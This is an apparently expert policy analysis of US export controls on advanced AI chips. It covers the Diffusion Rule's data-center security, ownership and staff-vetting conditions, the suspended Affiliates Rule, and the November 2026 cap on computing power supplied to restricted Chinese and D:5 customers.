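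Paragraph 17 requires "verifiable" procedures for sanitizing and disposing of whole servers when they become obsolete. Sanitization normally means removing data so that nobody can recover it, but a wiped chip still works, and a five-year-old AI chip may well find a buyer in China. BIS therefore also required that discarded chips not enable prohibited activities. The operator could destroy the chips and keep a witnessed record of the serial numbers, or ask BIS for permission to sell them to an acceptable buyer. BIS prescribed no method, so "verifiable" would have had to mean that an official could later match each serial number to a record of what happened to the chip.

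At each of these steps, the requirements depend on an honest operator, but many known diversions do not involve break-ins. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in which the AI developer supports the Diffusion Rule, cites Singaporean prosecutors' allegation that companies there ran a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Seals and inventories do little against a company that intends to pass the goods on. BIS had to rely on its vetting of owners, and on reports and visits, to catch such a company.

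### Whether FedRAMP High keeps out a state

The conditions existed chiefly because of China, whose intelligence services are among the most capable in the world. A data center that met FedRAMP High would be well protected by commercial standards, but it might not be able to keep out a determined state.

The "High" in FedRAMP High refers to how much harm a breach would cause, as defined in FIPS 199, not to how strong an attacker the system can resist. FedRAMP High also covers only unclassified information, and the US government keeps classified information on separate systems with stricter rules. It is therefore odd to treat FedRAMP High as sufficient for model weights that the government considers a national security asset.

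Experience with government cloud services also gives cause for concern. In 2023, hackers whom the US Cyber Safety Review Board linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge logins to the company's cloud email. They read the email of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the chip controls. The breach did not test FedRAMP High as a whole, and the attackers were after email rather than model weights. But they did not need to enter a building or know any victim's password, so fences and guards would not have stopped them.

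The best-known study of the question is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to compromising the supply chain, and defined five security levels based on the attacker each should withstand. The top level should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They concluded that AI developers could not yet reach that level, and that doing so would take years of work and require help from the national security community.

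AI systems also have weaknesses that older standards did not anticipate. SAFE-AI, a framework from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, builds on NIST's standards. It argues that organizations have to select controls with AI-specific threats in mind, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to mislead a model. An assessor using the ordinary High baseline might never look for these threats. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, adds that the security of model weights will matter more over time, so a standard that was adequate in 2025 would not necessarily have stayed adequate.

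BIS added break-in tests, design rules from intelligence facilities and limits on outgoing data, so it seems to have thought that FedRAMP High was not enough by itself. The data limits make sense only if one expects an attacker to get inside. These additions answer part of the criticism, though the yearly outside assessment covered only the break-in tests.

The host state is harder to guard against. The guards at an Omani data center are likely to live in Oman, and the force that responds within 15 minutes may well be the local police. If the government wanted access, or let a foreign partner have it, people who answer to that government would control most of the physical protections.

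The standard looks adequate for protecting the chips themselves. A state that sends agents to steal servers has to move tonnes of equipment unnoticed, and it can rent computing power or buy smuggled chips with much less trouble. Model weights are harder to protect, because a thief needs only one copy and nobody can get it back. I think the standard makes stealing them slower and more expensive for a state and stops most weaker attackers. A developer with a model that a major intelligence service badly wanted would have been unwise to rely on the standard.

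### Objections from industry

Companies complained that the same standard, FedRAMP High, was too demanding. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, made the fullest case in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), days before BIS published the rule. He argued that FedRAMP High exists to protect US government data, and that thousands of commercial data centers abroad did not meet it and had no reason to. He said yearly audits and special rules on staffing and access would "fundamentally change the economics" of building data centers worldwide. Oracle had been through the FedRAMP High process itself, so Glueck knew the cost firsthand, but Oracle had an obvious interest in lighter rules.

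Other evidence supports the point about fit. In comments on an earlier reform of FedRAMP, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) quoted a business as saying that there were only "relative handfuls" of government-centric data centers, that these lagged behind commercial ones, and that they might never have enough computing power for AI. A coalition letter published by the software industry association SIIA (2024) called some of the planned requirements "extensive, untested, and, in some cases, unclear".

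Glueck's objection about data location is weaker than it looks. FedRAMP High requires companies to keep US government data in the United States, which an overseas data center cannot do. But BIS asked for compliance "in a fashion certified as appropriate" to the VEU conditions, and a commercial site in Oman would normally hold no US government data. An assessor could reasonably have set that rule aside, though BIS should have said so.

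VEU status was voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes strict security as one of the conditions for exceeding the caps on chip exports. According to Anthropic, smaller orders, below about 1,700 H100 chips worth some $40 million, could go ahead without review. Glueck considered that allowance too small even for harmless cloud services, a shortfall that would have pushed operators back towards VEU status and its security rules. The disagreement is largely about how many chips an ordinary data center needs, and that number was rising quickly.

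The best reply came from Microsoft, another cloud company. Its February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI race*, attacked the caps but asked the government to keep the "qualitative security standards". Microsoft argued that certified, trusted data centers reduce the risk of diversion to China. On this view, good security is a reason to let a country have more chips, and an operator that pays for it should get something in return. Senators Warren and Rounds, from opposing parties, likewise asked the Trump administration to impose "robust security guardrails" on overseas data centers in any replacement rule.

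Microsoft had its own interest, since a large company with experience of government work can meet an expensive standard more easily than a new competitor. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) warned that Universal VEU would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud providers. Its comment did not discuss FedRAMP, but a high fixed cost for security would also have favored large providers.

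Both sides have a point, and a graduated standard could have addressed most of their concerns. A data center that holds the weights of a leading model needs everything in paragraphs 14 and 15, and probably more. One that runs a hospital's image-recognition software mainly needs to prevent its chips from being removed and to know who is using them. BIS reserved its strictest storage rules for 4E091 weights, but it applied the FedRAMP High baseline to every VEU data center.

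The dispute was never tested in practice, because BIS gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with any of these requirements. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had set a compliance date of 15 May 2025 for the rules on shipping and disposal, and 15 January 2026 for paragraphs 14 and 15. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. By the later date, FedRAMP was proposing changes to how it authorizes cloud services (Wiley Rein, 2026), so operators would have had to meet a standard that was still changing.

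Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule abolished the 4E091 category and with it the export definition that the weight-security rules depended on. BIS never made an operator pay for an assessment under paragraph 14, so Glueck's prediction can't be checked against actual bills.

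## Who may own, staff, enter or receive chips from the data center

BIS issued short rules in October 2024 on whom a data center operator must keep out, and much longer ones in January 2025. Under both, a person's employer mattered far more than their citizenship.

### The access bans of October 2024

The October 2024 Federal Register notice included two example conditions on access. One would require a data center to refuse access to "individuals working for entities and/or countries of concern", and the other to keep out "any national working for or on behalf of" a party on the Entity List.

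BIS named no country when it used the word "national" in the Entity List ban, although export lawyers often do, as in "Chinese national". The ban applied to citizens of any country who worked for a listed party. It therefore kept out a Canadian on a listed company's payroll but not a Chinese citizen with no link to a listed party. When BIS wrote a similar ban on receiving chips in January 2025, it used the clearer phrase "persons of any nationality".

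The ban on people working for countries of concern also depended on employment. Working for a country means working for its government or armed forces, so citizenship alone did not bring someone under the ban. The notice did not specify whether employees of state-owned banks or oil companies count as working for the state.

BIS did not define "access" either. Applicants had to describe their employees' physical and logical access, so BIS probably meant both entering the building and logging in to its systems. A separate example condition, on computing power, covered renting chips over a network.

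BIS required applicants to describe their business with parties on the Entity List and five other US lists, including the Treasury Department's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, which names people and companies under US sanctions. The Entity List ban did not extend to the other five lists, so an employee of a sanctioned bank that was not on the Entity List could have entered the data center unless BIS treated the bank as an "entity of concern".

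The example condition would have kept out employees of any company on the Entity List, however broad the restrictions on that company. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain that some entries restrict all items subject to the EAR and others only some.

BIS did not explain why it chose a test based on employer rather than nationality, but there are good reasons for it. An employer can give orders, pay for results and receive whatever the employee learns. A nationality test would also have been awkward in the Gulf, where foreigners do most private-sector jobs. The drawback of an employer test is that some governments can pressure their citizens wherever they work. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese engineer in Muscat may have parents in China through whom the government could apply pressure.

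### Owners, lenders and business partners

BIS's standard requirements of January 2025, in Supplement No. 10, set separate rules for who could own the operator, work in the building and receive chips from it. The rules for visitors were a lighter version of those for staff.

| Relationship to the data center | Paragraph | Whom the operator had to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Owning or influencing the operator | 13 | Interests that gave Macau or a D:5 country control or influence |
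| Working there without an escort | 18 | People on US sanctions lists, and people who had worked for a listed party or for the government of Macau or a D:5 country |
| Visiting under escort | 18 | No fixed category; the operator's own vetting plan decided |
| Receiving chips | 4 | Entities in or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, people working for listed parties or those governments, and people likely to help divert chips |

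Paragraph 13 required the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries to have no foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) linked to Macau or an arms-embargoed (D:5) country. The term comes from the US rules for companies that handle classified information. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations, whether or not it has used that power. An Omani operator is already foreign, so BIS limited the condition to FOCI linked to those places.

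BIS took a list of factors from those rules and added some of its own, including the company's record on unauthorized technology transfer and its financial viability. Financial viability matters to security because a company close to bankruptcy is easier to buy or pressure.

Citizenship was relevant to one factor in the assessment: counterintelligence concerns about senior managers' and owners' links to D:5 governments, companies or "nationals". A chief executive's Chinese business partner could therefore have counted against the company, even if the partner had no connection to the Chinese state. This factor was aimed mainly at people who owned or ran the operator rather than at its technicians.

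It is unclear how much foreign influence was too much. Paragraph 13 required operators to ensure that there were "no" such factors, but many of them are matters of degree. The rules for US contractors let a company limit foreign influence, for example by leaving sensitive decisions to government-approved directors. BIS cited only the list of factors, so an operator with a 10% Chinese shareholder could not tell whether a similar arrangement would have been enough.

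Paragraph 3 required operators to report the stakes that might create such influence. They had to tell BIS about any equity or similar debt held by a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or by anyone on the Entity List or SDN List. If the operator's shares traded mainly on an exchange in one of the low-risk countries, it could leave out investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. For any company worth more than $100 million, 1% is more than $1 million, so the dollar limit applied. In a company worth $10 billion, that is a stake of

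$1 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.01%.

An operator whose shares traded mainly in Muscat had no exemption and would have had to report even a stake of one share. BIS could then have weighed the stake under paragraph 13, but reporting a stake did not make it unacceptable.

Paragraph 3 also required the operator to follow the US rules on outbound investment as if it were American. Those rules restrict American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies. The operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. It also had to notify the US government of joint ventures and other cooperation with such companies.

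These duties also applied to parents and subsidiaries. If Oman's sovereign wealth fund owned the operator, the fund would have had to follow US rules on investment in China so that one of its companies could buy chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed concluded that companies would in many cases have to abandon ties to China, at least in AI, and that they were in effect voluntarily accepting US jurisdiction. These conditions would burden a diversified fund much more than a cloud company with no Chinese business.

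Paragraph 2 banned ties to "military end users" and "military-intelligence end users", including research agreements and joint activities. It covered staff only "in their professional capacities", so it would have barred an engineer from a joint research project with an army officer but not from a friendship with one. The definition of a military end user, in section 744.21 of the EAR, includes national armed forces and national police. BIS named no countries in paragraph 2, although it limited a similar ban in paragraph 9 mainly to Macau and the D:5 countries. Read literally, paragraph 2 would have stopped an Omani operator from running a joint project with Oman's police. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, since it wanted host governments to help protect the chips, but a careful applicant would have asked for confirmation.

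### Staff and visitors

Paragraph 18 required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the building or its "corresponding systems". The detailed rules applied only to people who could move around the data center without an escort. The operator had to check whether they were on a US sanctions list. It also had to check their employment history, and people who had worked for any of the following "should be excluded from consideration":

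- a government, intelligence service or military based in Macau or a D:5 country;
- a party on the Entity List, the SDN List or another sanctions list.

The operator had to do extra vetting of people who had worked for other companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, checking for continuing ties or obligations that might lead them to act for such a company. This partly answers the worry about pressure on citizens abroad, because the vetting concerned actual ties. But it applied only to people with that employment history, so it could have missed an engineer with parents in Chengdu who had spent a whole career in Oman. For such a person, BIS relied on the insider-threat program that paragraph 18 also required to detect when someone with legitimate access starts to misuse it.

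The exclusion had no time limit and no exception for harmless past jobs. In January 2025 the D:5 countries included Lebanon, Iraq and Sudan, which send many workers to the Gulf. A technician who had once taught in a Lebanese state school would count as having worked for a D:5 government, and on a literal reading could not have replaced a fan without someone else present. The exclusion used the word "should", which perhaps gave operators some room to make exceptions, but BIS used "must" for the vetting itself and did not explain the difference.

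The January rules were looser on escorted visitors than the October examples. The October ban would have excluded a Chinese diplomat on an escorted tour, because the diplomat works for a country of concern and the ban had no exception for escorted visitors. Under paragraph 18 of the January rules, the operator could have allowed the tour if its vetting plan permitted it.

The rules were also lighter for remote staff. A system administrator who never visited the site needed some vetting under the operator's plan, but the detailed vetting rules applied only to "unescorted access to the VEU data center". If that meant physical access to the building, a technician servicing fans would have faced a stricter background check than someone who could shut down every server from another country. The FedRAMP High baseline has its own staff-screening controls, which would have narrowed the gap.

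BIS gave operators one year to comply with paragraph 18, as it did for paragraphs 14 and 15. That would have been a short time for an operator that had to check the work history of every existing employee.

### Recipients of chips

Paragraph 4 barred the operator from transferring advanced chips, or computers containing them, to certain recipients without permission from BIS. These recipients included any entity located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and people of any nationality who worked for a D:5 government or a party on the Entity List, the SDN List or the State Department's nonproliferation lists. BIS also barred transfers to people "presenting a high risk of facilitating diversion", and left the operator to judge who they were.

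The list has gaps. BIS barred transfers to entities headquartered in China but did not mention those headquartered in Singapore with a Chinese parent. This probably made little difference, because paragraph 4 did not permit any transfer that otherwise needed a licence, and the 2023 chip rules already required a licence for companies with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country. The operator also needed separate permission to send chips to any third party, so paragraph 4 mainly indicated which requests BIS was least likely to grant.

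### Four people at the gate

A Chinese citizen who works for a Gulf cloud company and has no other ties to China can work in the server hall without an escort, because neither October ban applies and paragraph 18 does not exclude her. If she used to work for a private Chinese company, she needs extra vetting first. If she becomes chief executive, the ownership review under paragraph 13 also covers her connections.

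Under a separate part of the EAR, an employee's citizenship does matter. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign employee, BIS generally treats this as an export to the employee's country. An older version of BIS's *Entity List FAQs* discusses a company whose foreign engineers work in divisions that handle data on jet engine materials. Replacing servers rarely requires a chip's design secrets, but a data center operator would still have to check this rule before giving a foreign technician a manufacturer's confidential technical documents.

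The next visitor is a French consultant whom an Entity List company pays for advice. The October ban plainly covers her because she works for a listed party, whatever her nationality. The operator should refuse her even if she advises the listed company on its accounts and comes to the data center for a different client, because BIS's wording describes the person rather than the purpose of the visit. The January text is weaker on this point. Paragraph 4 would stop her from receiving chips, but paragraph 18 refers to "employment history", and a self-employed consultant could argue that she has never been the company's employee.

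BIS's general guidance applies a listed university's licence requirements to its employees, officers and trustees. It does not treat students as an integral part of the university in the same way, so enrollment is only a "red flag", a warning sign that a company must investigate before going ahead. A doctoral student who is also paid as a research assistant could count as either a student or an employee.

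The October ban did not cover former employees of a listed company, because BIS wrote "working" and not "worked". BIS allows companies to hire such people, although the old job is a red flag. Paragraph 18 was much stricter and barred them from unescorted access indefinitely, apparently even if BIS had listed the employer after they left. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has built mobile networks across the Gulf and joined the Entity List in 2019. A network engineer who left Huawei in 2015 would apparently still have been barred from unescorted access. The operator could have employed her in an office elsewhere or given her an escort. Someone on sabbatical from a listed organization, another case in the older BIS questions, is more like a current employee, because they can return to the job.

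The last example is a repair contractor from a maintenance firm in Dubai. If he replaces a failed chip under escort, the operator applies its own vetting plan, and the escort needs to know enough about servers to notice if he attaches something that should not be there. If he wants to take the chip back to his workshop, he would be receiving hardware, not just accessing it, and under section 748.15 the operator would need BIS's permission even if his employer had no connection with China.

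### The unlisted subsidiary

The contractor may work for an unlisted company whose parent is on the Entity List. For most of the list's history, BIS treated the two companies as separate. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* cites earlier BIS guidance that subsidiaries of listed companies were not restricted "per se". The restrictions covered a listed company's branches in the same country, because they were legally part of the company, but not subsidiaries with their own legal identity. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a newly created subsidiary until BIS found and listed it.

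BIS tried to end this with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the rule's formal title, automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by one or more listed parties. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury Department's sanctions rules.

Stakes held by different listed companies are added together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies whose stakes of 30% and 20% in a third company together reach the 50% threshold. The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. If listed company A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, then C is restricted because B is, even though A's indirect share of C is only 25%. But if A owns 49% of B and no other listed party owns a stake in B, neither B nor C is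 automatically restricted, even if A controls B's board.

The rule also reached foreign branches. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* describes BIS's example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. Before the rule, the restrictions usually didn't cover such an office unless BIS listed it separately.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, after which it was to return automatically. BIS expected the suspension to reduce licence applications by 245 over the year. Days before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The extension matches the US-China trade truce, under which China suspended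 its export restrictions on rare earth minerals in return. As of early December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary is therefore not restricted merely because its parent is listed.

Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring say the specific duty to resolve doubts about a company's ownership still applies. That is hard to reconcile with the Federal Register notice, which suspended every change the rule had made, including the new red flag on unknown ownership. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) takes the safer position that existing due diligence obligations continue. An exporter that knows its customer is buying for a listed parent cannot rely on the suspension.

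Even a fully active Affiliates Rule might not have settled whether a data center's access conditions cover a listed company's subsidiary. The rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to the subsidiary but did not add it to the list. The October example covered people working for "a party on BIS's Entity List", and the subsidiary's repair technician does not literally work for one. He might still be working on the parent's behalf, for example if the parent had asked for the visit. BIS could have avoided the problem by mentioning affiliates in the grant letter.

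### Hidden owners

All these rules depend on someone being able to find out who owns a company. BIS acknowledged "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions". A Chinese investor could hold its stake in a data center through a company in Singapore. The reporting rule in paragraph 3 refers to owners headquartered in a D:5 country, so the operator might not have reported the stake and might not have known where the money came from. BIS also wanted to know about stakes of 0.01%, far below the 3% or 5% at which stock markets commonly require shareholders to identify themselves.

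Companies can also restructure to get around a fixed threshold. A listed parent that owns 50% of a subsidiary can sell 1% to a friendly investor and keep control. BIS expected this and made a significant minority stake a red flag, kept its power to list affiliates below 50% ownership, and asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

Data Center VEU handled hidden ownership better than the Affiliates Rule did. Under the rule, an exporter has to investigate a stranger and is liable for a mistake even if it did not know about the listed owner. A VEU applicant had to explain its own ownership to get approval. The End-User Review Committee could refuse if the explanation was incomplete, and it could draw on intelligence that no exporter has. This approach works well for the data center's owners, whom the committee reviewed before approval, but much less well for contractors and chip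 buyers, who change constantly and whom the operator had to check by itself.

The November 2026 rule on remote access uses a broader test than 50% ownership. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. A data center whose customers withhold information may therefore lose its supply of chips.

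### Screening by name

Companies usually check people and firms with software that compares their names with US government lists. These checks can fail because one Chinese or Arabic name can have several English spellings, and thousands of people may share it. A different address does not rule out a match, since BIS applies the restrictions to a listed party wherever it is.

A bigger problem for the access bans is that the Entity List consists largely of organizations, while the operator has to screen individuals. The French consultant's own name is on no list, so the operator has to search for her employers and clients, which it knows only if she discloses them. BIS also warned that under the Affiliates Rule, its Consolidated Screening List, which combines the lists of several agencies, would no longer include every company under Entity List restrictions.

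The operator can reduce these risks by asking for a full work history, confirming it with past employers, and requiring staff and contractors to declare any new work. It would also have to repeat the search whenever BIS added names to the list, because they could include an employer it had already cleared. These checks would catch careless people and many dishonest ones. They would probably not catch an intelligence officer with a well-prepared false work history, so the operator would still need access limits and logs for staff who had passed every check.

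### Local employment law

An operator might be unable to follow BIS's conditions without breaking its own country's laws, which US export conditions do not override. Many countries ban discrimination by nationality or ethnic origin, and some limit what an employer may ask about a candidate's past.

The employer test avoids much of this conflict because people are excluded for working for a listed company rather than for being Chinese. The US State Department had faced this problem with its controls on weapons exports, which restricted some foreign companies' staff by nationality. In 2011 it let those companies screen employees for substantive contacts with embargoed countries instead, so nationality alone no longer ruled a person out.

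Paragraph 18 would still have caused legal problems in the EU, because almost everyone who has worked for the Chinese government is Chinese. EU law treats a neutral rule that mainly disadvantages one ethnic group as indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A Polish operator could probably defend keeping a former Chinese intelligence officer out of the server hall, but it would have more difficulty defending the permanent exclusion of someone who had once worked as a nurse in a Chinese state hospital.

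The operator could have offered the nurse an escort or a job elsewhere in the company, or asked BIS for an exception before accepting Validated End-User status. BIS could have prevented most such disputes by limiting the exclusion to recent or sensitive government work and leaving the rest to individual vetting, as it already did for people who had worked for private Chinese companies.

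## Limits on the computing power supplied to restricted parties

A company barred from receiving AI chips can still rent time on a cloud provider's chips. It sends its program and data over the internet and gets the results back. The chips stay in the provider's data center, so a ban on shipping them to that company does not prevent this use.

For years, BIS held that the EAR do not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to its users. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. When BIS later cut Chinese companies off from the best chips, renting was the obvious alternative. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition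 company, used cloud providers and other third parties to reach Nvidia's A100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to China.

BIS capped such rentals instead of banning them outright. A cap leaves small users alone and concentrates the checks on customers large enough to train or run a powerful model. A ban would also cover a student in Shanghai who rents one chip for an afternoon, and providers would have to investigate every customer, however small. However, a cap requires someone to choose a unit, set a number and decide whose use to add together.

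In its October 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS referred only to "prohibited thresholds" without specifying these limits, so each grant letter would have had to supply the figure.

### How BIS measures computing power

Since October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security has measured AI chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of an AI model's computation. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers involved.

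Chipmakers usually count both steps in their advertised speeds, so there is no need to double those figures again. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

The H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but the numbers are twice as long, so the result is the same. If a chip's result varies with bit length, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS disregards it.

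BIS calculates the "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each chip. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, whether they are running at full capacity or idle.

### Placement and training limits in the January 2025 standard

In January 2025, BIS also used TPP to limit where a company could put its own chips. Paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10 applied to holders of Universal VEU, the approval that covered many countries at once. It divided the world into the United States, a short list of low-risk countries, and all other eligible countries. The figures below are for a company that owns 400,000 H100s, which total about 6.3 billion TPP.

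| Location of the chips | Maximum share of the company's TPP | Maximum number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States and the low-risk list | 25% | 100,000 |
| Any one of those countries | 7% | 28,000 |
| Everywhere outside the United States, for a US-headquartered company | 50% | 200,000 |

The company would have had to spread its 25%, or 100,000 chips, across at least four countries, because the limit for each was 28,000. Building more at home would have raised that limit. Another 100,000 H100s in Ohio, for example, would have allowed 7,000 more in Oman. Newer chips used up the limit faster, since a B200, a later Nvidia chip with about 36,000 TPP, counted as much as 2.3 H100s.

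Paragraph 6 limited where a company could place its chips, but not who could use them. If the company had rented all 28,000 of its chips in Oman to a Chinese developer, it would still have met those limits. The limits were meant to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, which is a separate aim from denying it to China.

Paragraphs 7 and 8 restricted the training of certain powerful models and where their weights could be stored, but they did not restrict inference, the running of a finished model. A restricted party could therefore have used a VEU data center to run a chatbot for millions of people without violating either paragraph, although other conditions might still have prevented it.

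This distinction is hard for an operator to apply if it can see only that its chips are busy. Developers now often improve a model by having it produce many answers and then training it on the best ones. Most of the computing in such a project is inference, even though the purpose is training, so the operator would have trouble deciding which part it had to refuse.

### The cap of November 2026

In November 2026, BIS published a threshold for restricted customers' access to computing power. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The control also covers servers that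 contain the chips, and related software and technology.

In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so 757 chips are below it and 758 are just above. According to National Law Review, it takes only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s to cross the line, or four of the company's GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each. The cap stays the same in computing power but shrinks in hardware as chips improve.

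The new cap is low by earlier standards. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for smaller orders was 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. That allowance applied to shipments to any one buyer, while the new cap applies to the access that a data center gives restricted companies, so the two are not strictly comparable. In May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A cluster of 758 H100s needs roughly one megawatt, including cooling.

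Licence exceptions are not available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. WilmerHale notes that the control applies even if a US-headquartered company runs the foreign data center. It does not apply to data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Under section 744.24, a Chinese company can therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia but not in Warsaw. This difference may exist because the US government has more ways to investigate and stop misuse at home, but the customer gets the same computing power in both places.

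The control also applies after delivery. If a data center operator bought chips to serve Polish hospitals and later rents computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs permission. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand or inside a foreign-made server. Suppliers that ship without a licence must now warn their customers about this rule in writing and keep a record of the warning.

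#### Indirect customers

A restricted company could hire a firm in a third country to rent the chips for it. BIS tried to prevent this with the words "to or for". Holland & Knight explains that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if the supplier has reason to know that the customer is training models for a D:5 company, taking part in such training, or providing models to such a company.

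The last of these is very broad. A start-up in Singapore might train a customer-service model on 1,000 rented H100s and sell it to 50 airlines, one of them Chinese. The start-up is then providing a model to a D:5 company, although hardly any of its computing power serves that company. If all 1,000 chips count, the data center needs a licence because of one small sale. If only the Chinese airline's share counts, the data center is far below the threshold but has to work out that share. It is also unclear whether the start-up "provides" a model if it keeps the weights and only answers the airline's queries. BIS says it is concerned about companies that gain "significant volumes" of computing power, which supports counting only the share. A cautious data center would still ask the start-up about its Chinese customers before signing.

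#### When the supplier is presumed to know

A licence is required only if the supplier has "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier cannot avoid this requirement by not asking, because under Note 3 to the new control, BIS expects the supplier to be able to show how the data center checked who owns its customers.

If a data center withholds that information and the supplier ships anyway without resolving the red flag, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. A chipmaker that gets no answer from a data center in Jakarta, for example, cannot defend itself by saying that nobody mentioned a Chinese customer. BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a licence.

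#### Existing customers

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than 12 million TPP, to match the main control.

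A data center that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to the next generation of chips and to replacements for current chips. This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but a much weaker one to an operator with a full building and a long contract with a Chinese tenant.

#### Recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video in an app or the products on a shopping site. Chinese-owned apps need a lot of computing power for recommendations, and BIS judged that this use did not pose the same threat to national security. To use the exemption, the supplier must report the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has done.

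To qualify for the exemption, a system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things. It cannot generate new text, images, audio, video or software, or incorporate a generative model. This may exclude many modern recommenders. A shopping app that uses a language model to write a one-line summary under each product it suggests would probably lose the exemption. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so a supplier would need some evidence of what the chips are running at all hours.

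Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points out a contradiction in the rule. BIS wrote in the explanatory part that data centers serving recommender systems could continue for 90 days but would then need a licence, while the exemption in the regulation has no such limit. The regulation should normally prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

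### Whose chips count together

A separate, older control can require a licence even below 12 million TPP. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says this includes chips for a data center if such an entity is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the total computing power.

The table shows how both controls apply in a few cases. Each site has 10,000 H100s unless the table lists another size, and the restricted customer did not buy the chips itself.

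| Chips rented by restricted customers | Aggregate TPP | Over the 12 million cap? | Over half of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 at one site | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 700 at one site and 100 at a linked site | 12.7 million | Yes | No |
| 700 at one site and 100 at an unlinked site | 11.1 million and 1.6 million | No | No |
| 400 at a site with 600 chips | 6.3 million | No | Yes |
| 400 each for two unrelated companies at one site | 6.3 million each, 12.7 million together | Unsettled | No |

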